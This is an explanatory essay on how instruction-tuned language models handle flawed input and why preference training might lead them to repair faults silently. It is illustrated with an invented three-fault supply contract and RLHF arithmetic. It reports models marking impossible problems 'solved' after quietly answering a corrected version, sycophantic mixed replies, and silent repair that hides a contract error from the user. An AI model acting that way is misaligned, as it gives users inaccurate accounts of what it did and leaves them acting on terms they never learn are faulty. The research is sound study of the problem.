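# Robustness of instruction-tuned language models to incoherent, malformed or misplaced input

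## What counts as faulty input, and two meanings of robustness

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Much of what people send them is imperfect, such as hastily typed messages, documents pasted together from several drafts, and instructions that contradict themselves. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually still answer sensibly, often without mentioning the fault. That doesn't matter for a shopping list, but a lawyer who gives an assistant a contract may need to know about the fault more than anything else.

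Why the assistants behave this way is an open question. One possible cause is a stage of their training in which people rate competing answers, since people may prefer answers that go straight to the task. Researchers also use "robust" for two abilities that can conflict.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a misspelt word usually breaks into several. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues a request as it would any other text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the base model GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story requests.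 The researchers also gave the request to a version they had trained further, and it wrote the story.

That further training had two stages. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow instructions by training it on example requests paired with good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers, and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Preference-based fine-tuning then pushes the model towards answers that people rated higher. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request. The researchers used these rankings, through a formula called the preference loss, to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjusted the assistant so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

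### Malformed, incoherent and misplaced text

Malformed input has errors in its form, such as typos, missing words, scrambled letters or broken punctuation. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) includes a typical example, made by shuffling words: "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier , the to understand form." Most readers can correct it in a second or two.

Incoherent input has parts that do not fit together or makes no sense as a request, though it may be spelled perfectly. For example, Ouyang and colleagues asked their models why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

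Misplaced input is well-formed text in the wrong place, such as a clause under the wrong heading. There is nothing wrong with the clause itself, so a sentence-by-sentence check will miss the error.

A question that assumes a false fact is closely related to these inputs. Much of the relevant research is about false facts, and it applies only partly to contracts, because spotting a stray clause requires attention to the rest of the document rather than the knowledge of the world needed to spot a false fact.

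It also matters whether a fault lies in the text or in the model that reads it. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) separates these two sources, but defines a defect as a failure that someone observes when a particular model runs in a particular setting. That definition is practical for a software team but would be a poor one for a contract, because a fault that caused no model to fail would not count as a defect, even though it would still be in the contract when it was signed.

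The following supply contract is invented, and has three faults.

> **Supply agreement between Orrin Pumps (the Buyer) and Vale Castings (the Supplier)**
>
> 1. *Delivery.* The Supplier shall deliver 500 castings on the first working day of each month and send an invoice the same day.
> 2. *Payment.* The Buyer shall pay each invoice within 13 days of receiving it, except in cases of wilful misconduct.
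> 3. *Late payment.* Interest of 1% a month shall run from the 31st day after the Buyer receives the invoice.
> 4. *Suspension.* If the Buyer has not paid by the end of the 30-day payment period, the Supplier may stop deliveries.
> 5. *Liability.* Neither party's total liability under this agreement shall exceed £200,000. Visitors to the Supplier's yard shall park in the marked bays.

The "13 days" in clause 2 contradicts clauses 3 and 4, which are both based on 30 days. Somebody probably heard or typed "thirteen" for "thirty". The error began as a typing slip, but 13 is a valid number, so a spelling checker would not flag it. The contract is incoherent even though it contains no malformed words.

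The parking sentence in clause 5 is misplaced and harmless. Delete it and no other clause changes its meaning.

The phrase "except in cases of wilful misconduct" is also in the wrong clause, and this changes two obligations. It belongs after the liability cap, where it would stop a party that deliberately harms the other from relying on the £200,000 limit. As the contract stands, the cap has no exception, and clause 2 seems to excuse the Buyer from paying on time in some undefined case of misconduct.

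### Five ways to answer

Suppose the Buyer's bookkeeper pastes in the contract and asks when the company's payment is due. A model could reply in at least five ways.

- **Silent repair:** "Within 30 days."
- **Repair with a flag:** "Probably within 30 days. Clause 2 has 13, but clauses 3 and 4 assume 30, so check with the Supplier."
- **A clarifying question:** "Clauses 2 and 4 give different periods. Do you have an earlier draft that settles it?"
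- **A literal answer:** "Within 13 days."
- **A derailed answer:** "Within 17 days," or anything else that comes from the fault throwing the model off course.

Flagging means telling the user that something in the text is wrong or out of place. Both kinds of repair rest on a charitable reading, which takes a text to mean what its author most plausibly intended, even where that differs from the literal wording. The essay *authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly* defends a narrower kind of charity, choosing the coherent interpretation where one is available, and objects to ignoring an author's words in order to guess what the author was thinking. On that view, turning 13 into 30 is an edit rather than an interpretation, and whoever makes it should say so.

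The literal answer can also cause harm. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave code-writing models a buggy program with a confident human diagnosis that pointed to the wrong place. The open-source models did worse with this diagnosis than with none. In the contract, though, the literal answer happens to be safe, because a company that pays by day 13 is on time under either reading. Still, as with silent repair, the bookkeeper never learns of the clash.

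People do not agree on the right response either. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) describes participants who received an instruction that did not match their task. One worked out the intended task completely. Others took the instruction literally, read it more loosely, or changed their reading as they went along.

A reply can fit more than one of the five types. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models a problem about a beam resting on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads lift the beam's left end, but in the faulty version a gauge reading shows that end moving down. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and marked the problem "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then solved the problem without the gauge reading and marked it "solved". Haiku 4.5 based its answer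 on the impossible reading. Fable 5.1's reply is a repair with a flag for anyone who reads the prose, but a silent repair for software that reads only the final status.

A flag can also be too subtle for a human reader to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements into requests for study material or academic papers and found some form of objection in 65.3% of the replies. Many objections were indirect, and 29.4% of all replies mixed objection with praise or agreement. A study with 300 people suggested that such mixed replies may not correct the reader's mistaken belief.

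### Answer robustness and reporting robustness

In most technical work, robustness means giving the same good answer despite faulty input. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it in roughly this way, as consistent performance and accurate, relevant replies when the input is unexpected or disturbed. We can call this ability "answer robustness". To measure it, researchers damage a set of test questions and see how far the score falls. A model that repairs the input and answers correctly counts as successful, whether or not it tells the user about the repair. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of protecting models against damaged instructions. Self-denoising, in which a model cleans up the instruction before acting on it, gave the largest gains on average.

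The other ability, "reporting robustness", is reliably reporting the fault. Reporting can be prompted, when the user asks the model to look for faults, or unprompted, when the user asks for something else and the model flags the fault anyway. The two measures of this ability are recall, the share of real faults that the model flags, and precision, the share of its flags that point to real faults.

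Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mis-prompt*, tested the unprompted form on 13 models of the 2024 generation. They scored separately whether a reply showed that there was an error, located it, corrected it, and helped the user to ask a better question. GPT-4o's detection score (F1, which combines recall and precision) was 72.99 out of 100 on factual errors and 6.50 on errors of spelling, grammar and punctuation. Zeng and colleagues take the 6.50 as a failure, and observe that GPT-4o tends to overlook language errors and answer directly. The same direct answers could get full marks on a test of answer robustness. A low score on errors like "13 days" would be a worry, but a low score on commas is not much of one, because few users want a note about every missing comma.

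How much to report depends on the job. For the supply contract, a reasonable division of labour would be this:

| Fault | A helpful summariser | A careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "13 days" in clause 2 | Gives 30 days as the likely period, with one sentence on the clash, because the reader may act on the date | Sets clauses 2, 3 and 4 side by side, proposes 30 and leaves the decision to the parties |
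| Parking sentence in clause 5 | Leaves it out | Lists it as a minor point, to move or delete |
| Misconduct exception in clause 2 | Reports the cap as it stands, without an exception, and mentions the stray words | Puts it at the top of the list, explains the effect on clauses 2 and 5 and drafts a correction |

A busy manager would probably prefer this summary to either of those: "The Buyer pays within 30 days. Each party's liability stops at £200,000, except for wilful misconduct." A model given a corrected contract would write much the same, so the summary would pass a test of answer robustness that compares summaries of the damaged and clean contracts. But it reports none of the three faults, and it leaves the manager believing that the liability cap has an exception when the actual contract contains none.

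The same conflict affects remedies. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which unrelated sentences sharply raised error rates on mathematical problems, and telling the model to ignore such noise helped. That advice is sound for mathematical problems, but a contract reviewer who followed it would skip the parking sentence and might well skip the misconduct exception too.

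Developers want both abilities. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to look for the most plausible meaning. They also write that a model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Applied to contracts, this is close to the behavior in the reviewer's column.

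### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that preference-based fine-tuning increases silent repair. To test it, an experimenter would give the same faulty texts, with the same ordinary requests, to versions of one model from immediately before and after the preference stage, and keep only the replies that follow the charitable reading. If the hypothesis is right, a larger share of those replies will lack a flag after the preference stage.

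The restriction to repaired replies matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose that before the preference stage a model repairs 40 of 100 faulty texts and flags 10 of those repairs, leaving 30 silent. Afterwards it repairs 80 and flags 40, leaving 40 silent. Silent repairs have increased only because the model has become better at repair. The share of repairs it flags has doubled from a quarter to a half, so the increase in silent repairs should not be blamed on the ratings.

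The suspicion has some basis. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user meant and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. For the final evaluation, their list of helpful behaviour included "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." The same list recommends asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, so the guidance did not favour staying silent about faulty input in general.

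The habit may instead come from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. People constantly answer one another's messages without remarking on the typos, and a model trained on their writing could have learned to do the same. The sock question offers a little support, because both models accepted its premise. GPT-3, the base model, wrote about tasting the essence of enlightenment, and the tuned model supplied theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their training data held too few questions with false premises, which would mean the tuned model failed for lack of examples. The sock question is limited evidence, though, because it was a single hand-picked example and nobody had set GPT-3 up to answer questions.

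Alternatively, the model may never detect the fault. It might answer "30 days" simply because 30 fits two clauses and 13 appears in one, without registering any conflict internally. Yang and Wang have one class for replies in which the model neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it, and another for replies in which it runs a check that reveals the flaw but draws the wrong conclusion. Sonnet 5 gave the second kind of reply on 14 of 30 impossible problems.

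Alternatively, the model may detect the fault but not have been asked to report one. The evidence for this is more direct. Across three recent models, Yang and Wang counted 12 replies out of 90 that failed to reject an impossible problem. All 12 stated the flaw, but 11 answered a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". The researchers later retested four models from one provider, offering "flawed" as a status and asking for the defect and a reason. Rejection of impossible problems rose significantly in three of the four, though three also solved fewer of the valid problems. AI raters judged whether a reply stated the flaw, with no human check, and the problems came from mechanics, so the result is only suggestive for contracts.

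This last explanation is compatible with the hypothesis, because preference ratings could train a model to mention faults only when asked. Distinguishing the two requires testing the model before and after the preference stage, each time with and without a request to look for faults. If the model finds faults on request but omits them from ordinary replies at both stages, the ratings did not create that gap. A gap that appears only after the preference stage would support the hypothesis, while poor detection even on request would suggest that the model cannot detect the fault.

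No known study has made that comparison for silent repair. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen came close in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, which compared the original, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of GPT-3. Their tasks included judging whether sentences were acceptable, which is a form of prompted detection. They did not test whether a model would mention a bad sentence while doing another task.

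## How a model recovers the intended text from a damaged one

A model that tells the bookkeeper "within 30 days" has replaced the 13 in clause 2 with its own number. Whether that is reasonable depends on how strongly the rest of the contract suggests 30 and how easily somebody could have mistyped 30 as 13. Psychologists who study reading combine these two considerations in the noisy-channel account.

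### The noisy-channel account

The account treats the words on the page as a possibly damaged copy of the words the writer meant. The reader works backwards from the copy, using Bayes' rule:

> P(intended text | observed text) ∝ P(intended text) × P(observed text | intended text)

P(intended text) is the prior, the probability that the writer would mean this text, judged before looking at the doubtful words. P(observed text | intended text) is the probability that the intended text would come out as the text on the page. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the reader calculates the product for every candidate and divides each product by the sum of them all. The result is the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the text on the page.

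For clause 2, suppose that the parties can only have meant 30 days or 13. Suppose also that a typist who means 30 types 13 in 1% of cases, and that a typist who means 13 gets it right in 99%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on the prior:

| Prior for 30 | Meant 30, typed 13 | Meant 13, typed 13 | Posterior for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 | about 0.16 |
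| 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 | 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | about 0.91 |

The more strongly a reader expects one wording, the more readily they should treat a different wording as an error. If a contract says 13 days and the reader's prior probability for 30 was 0.95, they should still believe the 13, because contracts with a 13-day period are more common than the slip of writing 13 for 30. If the prior was 0.999, such contracts are rarer than the slip, so the reader should conclude that 30 was intended.

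The posterior also depends on the chance of the slip. If that chance were 0.01% instead of 1%, 30 would have a posterior of only about 0.09, even with a prior of 0.999.

The formula doesn't determine whether the model should mention the repair. A posterior of 0.91 leaves about a one in eleven chance that the parties meant 13 days, and a lawyer would want to know that.

### Human readers make the same kind of repair

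Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Similarly, "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it compares.

The noisy-channel account helps explain why some of these odd comparisons sound better than others. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) counted the edits needed for each plausible correction of such sentences, estimated the prior with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and combined the two into a posterior. The posterior accounted for some of the variation in the illusion's strength that the paper's other measures did not.

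Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, ran 12 psychological experiments on ChatGPT and the smaller chat model Vicuna, presenting each item 1,000 times. One experiment used implausible sentences that a small correction would make plausible. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" needs a "to" added, while "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" needs its "to" removed. Since people drop words more readily than they add them, the noisy-channel account predicts that readers will repair the first sentence more often. ChatGPT followed this pattern, interpreting the daughter as the one who received the candle more often in the first sentence than in the second.

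ChatGPT also showed a version of the Moses illusion. It detected fewer errors in questions that called Snoopy a cat than in questions that called him a mouse, presumably because Snoopy is a dog and a cat is more like a dog than a mouse is. Vicuna showed neither effect. Both models had already been trained as assistants, and they differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of training matters. The resemblance to people is also incomplete. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) reports that illusions of syntax trick language models more easily than illusions of meaning do.

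### From broken tokens to whole words

The noisy-channel account describes what a good reader should conclude, but not how a language model reaches that conclusion. For a misspelt word, the difficulty begins with the tokens. "Young" is a single token in many models, but a model may receive the misspelling "youneg" as "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with age.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token's position. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions only. A feed-forward network, made of many small units called neurons, then processes each position separately. The hidden state at a word can therefore reflect the words before it but not the words after it.

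Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the layer at which a model combines the pieces of a split word into the whole word. They took words that the base model Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and cut each into two to five pieces. At every layer, they checked whether the hidden state at the last piece matched the original word better than it matched any other entry in the model's vocabulary. At the best layer, about halfway through the model, this was true for more than 80% of the words, and it was true for 93.2% in at least one layer.

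The researchers then misspelled words by swapping, deleting or inserting letters. The best layer recovered only about 40% of these words, and 66% were recovered in at least one layer, so misspelled words are evidently harder to recover than words split in unusual places.

Kaplan and colleagues think that the model has an "inner lexicon", a store of known words in its feed-forward layers that includes words missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary. For 85% of the words they examined, a feed-forward layer added the meaning of the whole word to its last token before the word appeared in the hidden state. The store is incomplete, since 22.6% of words that normally take several tokens were not recovered as whole words at any layer.

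In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) followed the assembly more closely using activation patching, a technique that copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see what changes. The model recovered "poor" well from the pieces "po" and "or", but failed to recover "error" from "err" and "or". When they copied the output of one early attention layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the hidden state near the end of the network resembled "poor". They conclude that attention passes along a signal from the earlier piece and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece. They found the same division of labour in twelve models.

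Some ways of splitting a word can lead a model to predict the wrong text next. In one study, when "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". All the words in the study were spelled correctly, so it explains how a model handles unusual pieces but does not directly test typos.

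### Typo neurons and typo heads

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the effect of wrong characters from that of unusual splits into tokens. They gave ten models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each definition that a model answered correctly, they made two altered versions. One had a random letter or digit inserted into the most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan". The other kept the correct spelling but divided the text into as many tokens as the version with typos, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung".

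They then gave every neuron a score:

> Δ = activity on typos − the larger of (activity on clean text, activity on split text)

A neuron scores high if it responds to the typo itself and not only to the extra tokens. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons". All the models had many of them in the middle layers, which the researchers associate with the use of wider context. The Gemma 2 models also had many in the early layers, while the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the late layers. The researchers link both the early and late layers to the processing of neighbouring tokens.

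If typo neurons repair typos, switching them off should hurt answers to damaged definitions and leave clean ones alone. These are the accuracies for the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models:

| Model and text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2B, one typo | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 27B, clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 27B, one typo | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

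The typo neurons matter more than random ones. But without them the small model scored 16 points lower on clean text and 13 points lower on text with a typo, so they can't be dedicated to correcting spelling. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also help with grammar and word structure in general. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

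A similar search for "typo heads" measured how evenly each attention head spreads its attention over the text. The heads that changed most spread it more widely when there was a typo, which would be consistent with using clues from the whole definition. But the evidence that these heads repair typos is weak. In the largest Gemma 2 model, switching off typo heads cut accuracy on damaged definitions from 0.95 to 0.67, but switching off the same number of random heads cut it to 0.33. Typo heads did matter more than random ones in the smallest Gemma 2 model and the two smallest Qwen 2.5 models. In several others, switching off either kind made most answers wrong, so the two are hard to compare. This evidence suggests that repair is part of how the model processes any text.

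### When spelling is enough and when it is not

Researchers disagree about how much the surrounding words help. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for instance. They also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with blanks. In three Llama models, the hidden state of a lightly scrambled word became almost identical to that of the original by the last layer. With all the inner letters scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the context made almost no difference in either case. Human readers, by contrast, rely more on context as a word becomes harder to recognise.

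This seems to contradict Tsuji and colleagues, who give wider context a central role. The choice of words may explain part of the difference, because Wei and colleagues used words of at least ten letters, and few long words resemble each other closely. Short words are more ambiguous. For example, "form" and "from" become the same word if the reader ignores the order of the inner letters. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, argues that relatively few English words collide in this way, and that those that do tend to appear in contexts different enough to make them easy to tell apart. Context would then matter only for a minority of words, and a test on long words would miss most of them.

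The studies also differ in where they measured. Wei and colleagues examined the hidden state at the scrambled word, before the model had processed anything after it. Tsuji and colleagues also measured activity just before the answer, when the whole definition was available.

Stronger models can restore badly damaged text when asked to. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 scored about 96 out of 100 for recovering sentences in which the letters of every word were scrambled. GPT-3.5-turbo scored about 73 and Falcon-180b about 13. When the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, Falcon-180b scored about 88, so it depended heavily on those two letters.

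This ability doesn't help with "13 days", which contains no misspelling. A model can infer 30 only from the other clauses and from what it has learned about contracts in general.

### Filling a gap in a contract

*Generative Gap Filling*, a legal study by Arbel and Hoffman from August 2026, measured how well readers can recover missing text. The researchers hid one negotiated term in each of three real contracts. Participants read the rest of the contract and a short description of a dispute, then chose among four possible outcomes. Because the researchers knew the hidden term, they could mark the answers right or wrong.

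One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper. Its hidden term gave the agency its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency's gross negligence prevented it. In the invented dispute, the rapper cancelled after a fall, so the right answer was that the agency still received its full commission. The other contracts concerned a law firm's fee and a supply of bottles.

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The 465 lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached nearly 60%. Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88.3%.

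Much of this success came from general knowledge of how such deals usually work. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract and gave the models only its title and the dispute, accuracy was still 68%. In the disputes over the law firm's fee and the bottles, the models did no worse without the contract. In the talent agency dispute, their accuracy fell almost to chance, because the deal was unusual and the answer depended on the contract's wording.

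In a second test, on 119 recent commercial contracts, the models were right 87% of the time overall, similar to the first result. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal rule, and 59.8% when it went against that rule. Arbel and Hoffman treat this comparison as suggestive because an AI model sorted the clauses into the two groups. Even 59.8% is far above chance, which indicates that the models used the text of the particular deal.

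A follow-up question about the bottle contract asked what price the manufacturer could charge for unwanted bottles. The hidden clause allowed either current prices or the cost of raw materials plus storage. Models got the price wrong in all 84 runs where they had answered the main question correctly. In 81 of those runs, they were misled by a prominent number elsewhere in the document and chose the ordinary contract price printed in section 1.

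Arbel and Hoffman tested missing contract terms but not wrong ones, so what follows is an inference. To fill a gap, a model needs a strong expectation of what belongs there, which is the prior in the noisy-channel formula. A model that could confidently supply "30 days" if clause 2 had a blank also has a high prior for 30 when clause 2 has "13". The better it is at filling the gap, the less it depends on the words that are actually there, and the more easily it can answer as though the clause said 30. The misplaced misconduct exception carries a similar risk, because a model may expect that exception to be attached to a liability cap.

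A strong expectation of what a text will say should also make a wrong term stand out, just as a good reviewer catches errors because she knows what ought to be there. This helps the user only if the model reports the clash. If the model simply acts on the more probable reading, the user may not learn of the error.

The expectation can also be wrong, and the figures for unusual clauses suggest this happens fairly often. Suppose 5% of contracts like this one set a 13-day period, but the model behaves as though only 0.1% did. It will then treat 30 as about 91% likely to be the intended number, when the correct figure is about 16%. In most such cases, it would be replacing a term the parties chose.

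### What next-word prediction alone can explain

A base model learns only to predict what comes next, but that task already rewards repair. If the next word depends on what the writer meant and not on the slip, the best possible prediction is an average over the texts the writer might have meant:

> P(next word | observed text) = Σ P(next word | intended text) × P(intended text | observed text)

The sum includes every candidate, weighted by its posterior probability. A model that predicts well on text with occasional mistakes therefore has to behave as though it were weighing what the writer meant, even though nobody has asked it to correct anything.

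The formula also suggests how doubt can disappear from an answer. Suppose the posterior for 30 is 0.91 and the reply must be a single number. An ideal predictor gives "30" a probability of about 0.91 and "13" about 0.09. If the software picks the most probable word, the user sees only "30".

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) provides direct evidence that learning to predict is enough for simple repairs. Garg and Beck trained two small transformers from scratch, only to continue undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When 40% of the numbers in a sequence were corrupted, the larger network still got half its answers right. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it could get half its answers right with 90% corrupted.

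Garg and Beck also used activation patching to see where the repair takes place. In the first layer, restoring the activity at the corrupted positions had by far the largest effect. A few layers later this had almost no effect, and the activity at the undamaged positions mattered instead, followed by the activity at the point of prediction. They found the same progression in five instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. In those models, a simple classifier could tell corrupted prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers. The models therefore contain information about the damage, but this does not prove that they use it when they write a reply.

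A number sequence is much more regular than a contract, because dozens of intact numbers all follow the same rule. The Llama2-7B results provide some evidence about ordinary language, since that base model recovered many misspelt English words without any training as an assistant. Together, these studies make it unlikely that preference-based fine-tuning creates the ability to repair damaged text.

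It is harder to tell when a model learned to repair an error without mentioning it. The answers "30 days" and "30 days, although clause 2 has 13" both make the same repair, so evidence about repair cannot show whether a model learned to leave out the error in pretraining or later. Instruction tuning could make a model more or less likely to mention errors, depending on whether the example answers mention them. Preference ratings could also have either effect, depending on whether raters like answers that do.

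## How preference ratings could reward reading past faults

Preference ratings would encourage silent repair if raters liked a reply less for mentioning a fault. A rater might compare two replies to the bookkeeper's question about the supply contract. One reads, "Payment is due within 30 days." The other begins, "Clause 2 has 13 days, but clauses 3 and 4 assume 30. It is probably 30." If raters usually choose the first, training will make the model point out errors less often. The size of the drop depends on how strong the preference is and how strongly training optimizes for it.

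### From a rating to a reward

Preference-based fine-tuning often goes by the name RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score, or reward, that the reward model gives to answer A, and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

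Training adjusts the scores to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs that raters compared:

> loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is large when the formula gives a low probability to the choice the rater made. Ouyang and colleagues used this loss. Their contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each request produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

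Suppose that raters choose the smooth reply over the flagged one 65% of the time. This percentage is invented. The average loss is smallest when the formula also gives 65%, and that fixes the gap:

> r(smooth) − r(flagged) = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

### From a reward to a changed model

The next step adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Pushed too far, this can produce strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

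> objective = average reward − β × drift

The drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / starting probability). A small β lets the model move far from its starting point if that raises its reward. Ouyang and colleagues measured drift from their instruction-tuned model. In their main version, they also mixed in some ordinary next-word prediction because the preference stage had lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests.

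The model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

> new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this as an exponential reweighting of the starting model towards answers with higher reward. With only two kinds of reply, it becomes a rule about odds:

> new odds of a flag = starting odds of a flag × e^(−gap / β)

If the starting model flags the error in half of its replies, the starting odds are 1. With a gap of 0.62 and β = 1, the new odds are about 0.54, so the model flags the error in 35% of replies. With β = 0.1, the new odds are about 0.002, and the share falls to 0.2%. The same rule gives the results for other preferences:

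| Raters who prefer the smooth reply | Flags when β = 1 | Flags when β = 0.5 | Flags when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 65% | 35% | 22% | 0.2% |

When β is 1, the share of replies that contain a flag matches the share of raters who preferred one. When β is 0.1, training amplifies a modest majority until the minority's preference almost disappears. In the bottom row, 35% of raters preferred the flag, but only about one in 500 replies would contain it. If a small majority of raters preferred flags instead, the same training would make flags common.

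These figures assume that the reward depends only on whether the reply contains a flag, and that training reaches the optimum. The first assumption can be loosened to let raters care about tone, for example, as long as a good tone is equally common in replies with and without a flag. Length and accuracy could change the result, because a reply with a flag is likely to be longer and may be more accurate. The second assumption is false in practice, since developers stop training well before any exact optimum.

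*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that preference training changes a model's answers more when they are more mixed to begin with. If a model flags errors in 2% of its replies before the preference stage, that stage can lower the rate by at most two percentage points, so most of the model's failure to flag errors must come from earlier training.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training the assistant, by generating several answers and sending the one with the highest score. In the simplified case, the user sees a flag only if every candidate contains one. If half of the model's answers flag the error and the software picks the best of four, only about 6% of users see a flag. A reward model that slightly favoured smooth replies would have the same effect here as one that strongly favoured them.

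### What the InstructGPT raters saw

Whether real raters prefer smooth replies depends partly on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained the InstructGPT models, were unusually open in their paper about how the contractors worked.

When rating answers for training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluation. The published excerpt of the guidelines comes from that evaluation, so it is weak evidence about what the contractors rewarded during training.

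The excerpt's advice against overly long answers would count against a flag, but other parts of it would favour one. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer is supposed to refute the premise, and the excerpt treats "It's not totally clear" as a bad reply. It also allows a much more helpful answer to be rated above a slightly more truthful one only outside high-stakes areas, which include medical and legal advice. A rater who applied this to the supply contract would have good reason to choose the reply with the flag.

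The rating form had an overall score from 1 to 7 and boxes for problems such as failing to follow the instruction, making things up, or giving harmful advice. It had no box for failing to notice a mistake in the user's text. Contractors could still lower the overall score for that, but nothing on the form reminded them to.

The contractors also had less at stake than the users. A contractor who finds "within 30 days" plausible can move on to the next task, while a bookkeeper who relies on it may pay late. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors, who did not write the requests, might misjudge what a user had intended.

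Most of the requests were too short to contain a fault like the one in clause 2. Half of those used to train the reward model had 64 tokens or fewer, or roughly 50 words. About 4% of the requests were for summaries. The raters must rarely have seen two clauses that contradicted each other.

Contractors were told to skip very unclear requests, so the reward model received no comparisons for any they skipped. Some doubtful requests remained, and the contractors labelled about 8% of the reward model's training requests as ambiguous. The reward model still scores answers to very unclear requests, but those scores are guesses based on clearer requests, for which a direct answer is usually best. The final training step used about 31,000 customer requests that no contractor had rated. If some of these were very unclear, the model was learning how to handle them from scores that weren't based on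 human judgements of such requests.

The example answers used in instruction tuning could have trained the model not to mention a request's faults even before preference ratings were used. For requests the contractors wrote themselves, half of the example answers had 18 tokens or fewer. Short answers were natural because many of these requests came with worked examples to imitate, but 18 tokens leave little room to mention the user's mistakes.

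### Direct answers and clarifying questions

A clarifying question resembles a flag because it interrupts the task to tell the user that something is unclear. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that ratings might discourage such questions because raters usually judge a single reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. A full answer based on a guess looks finished, while the benefit of a question appears only after the user has replied. Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as speculation and did not measure whether human raters prefer the guess.

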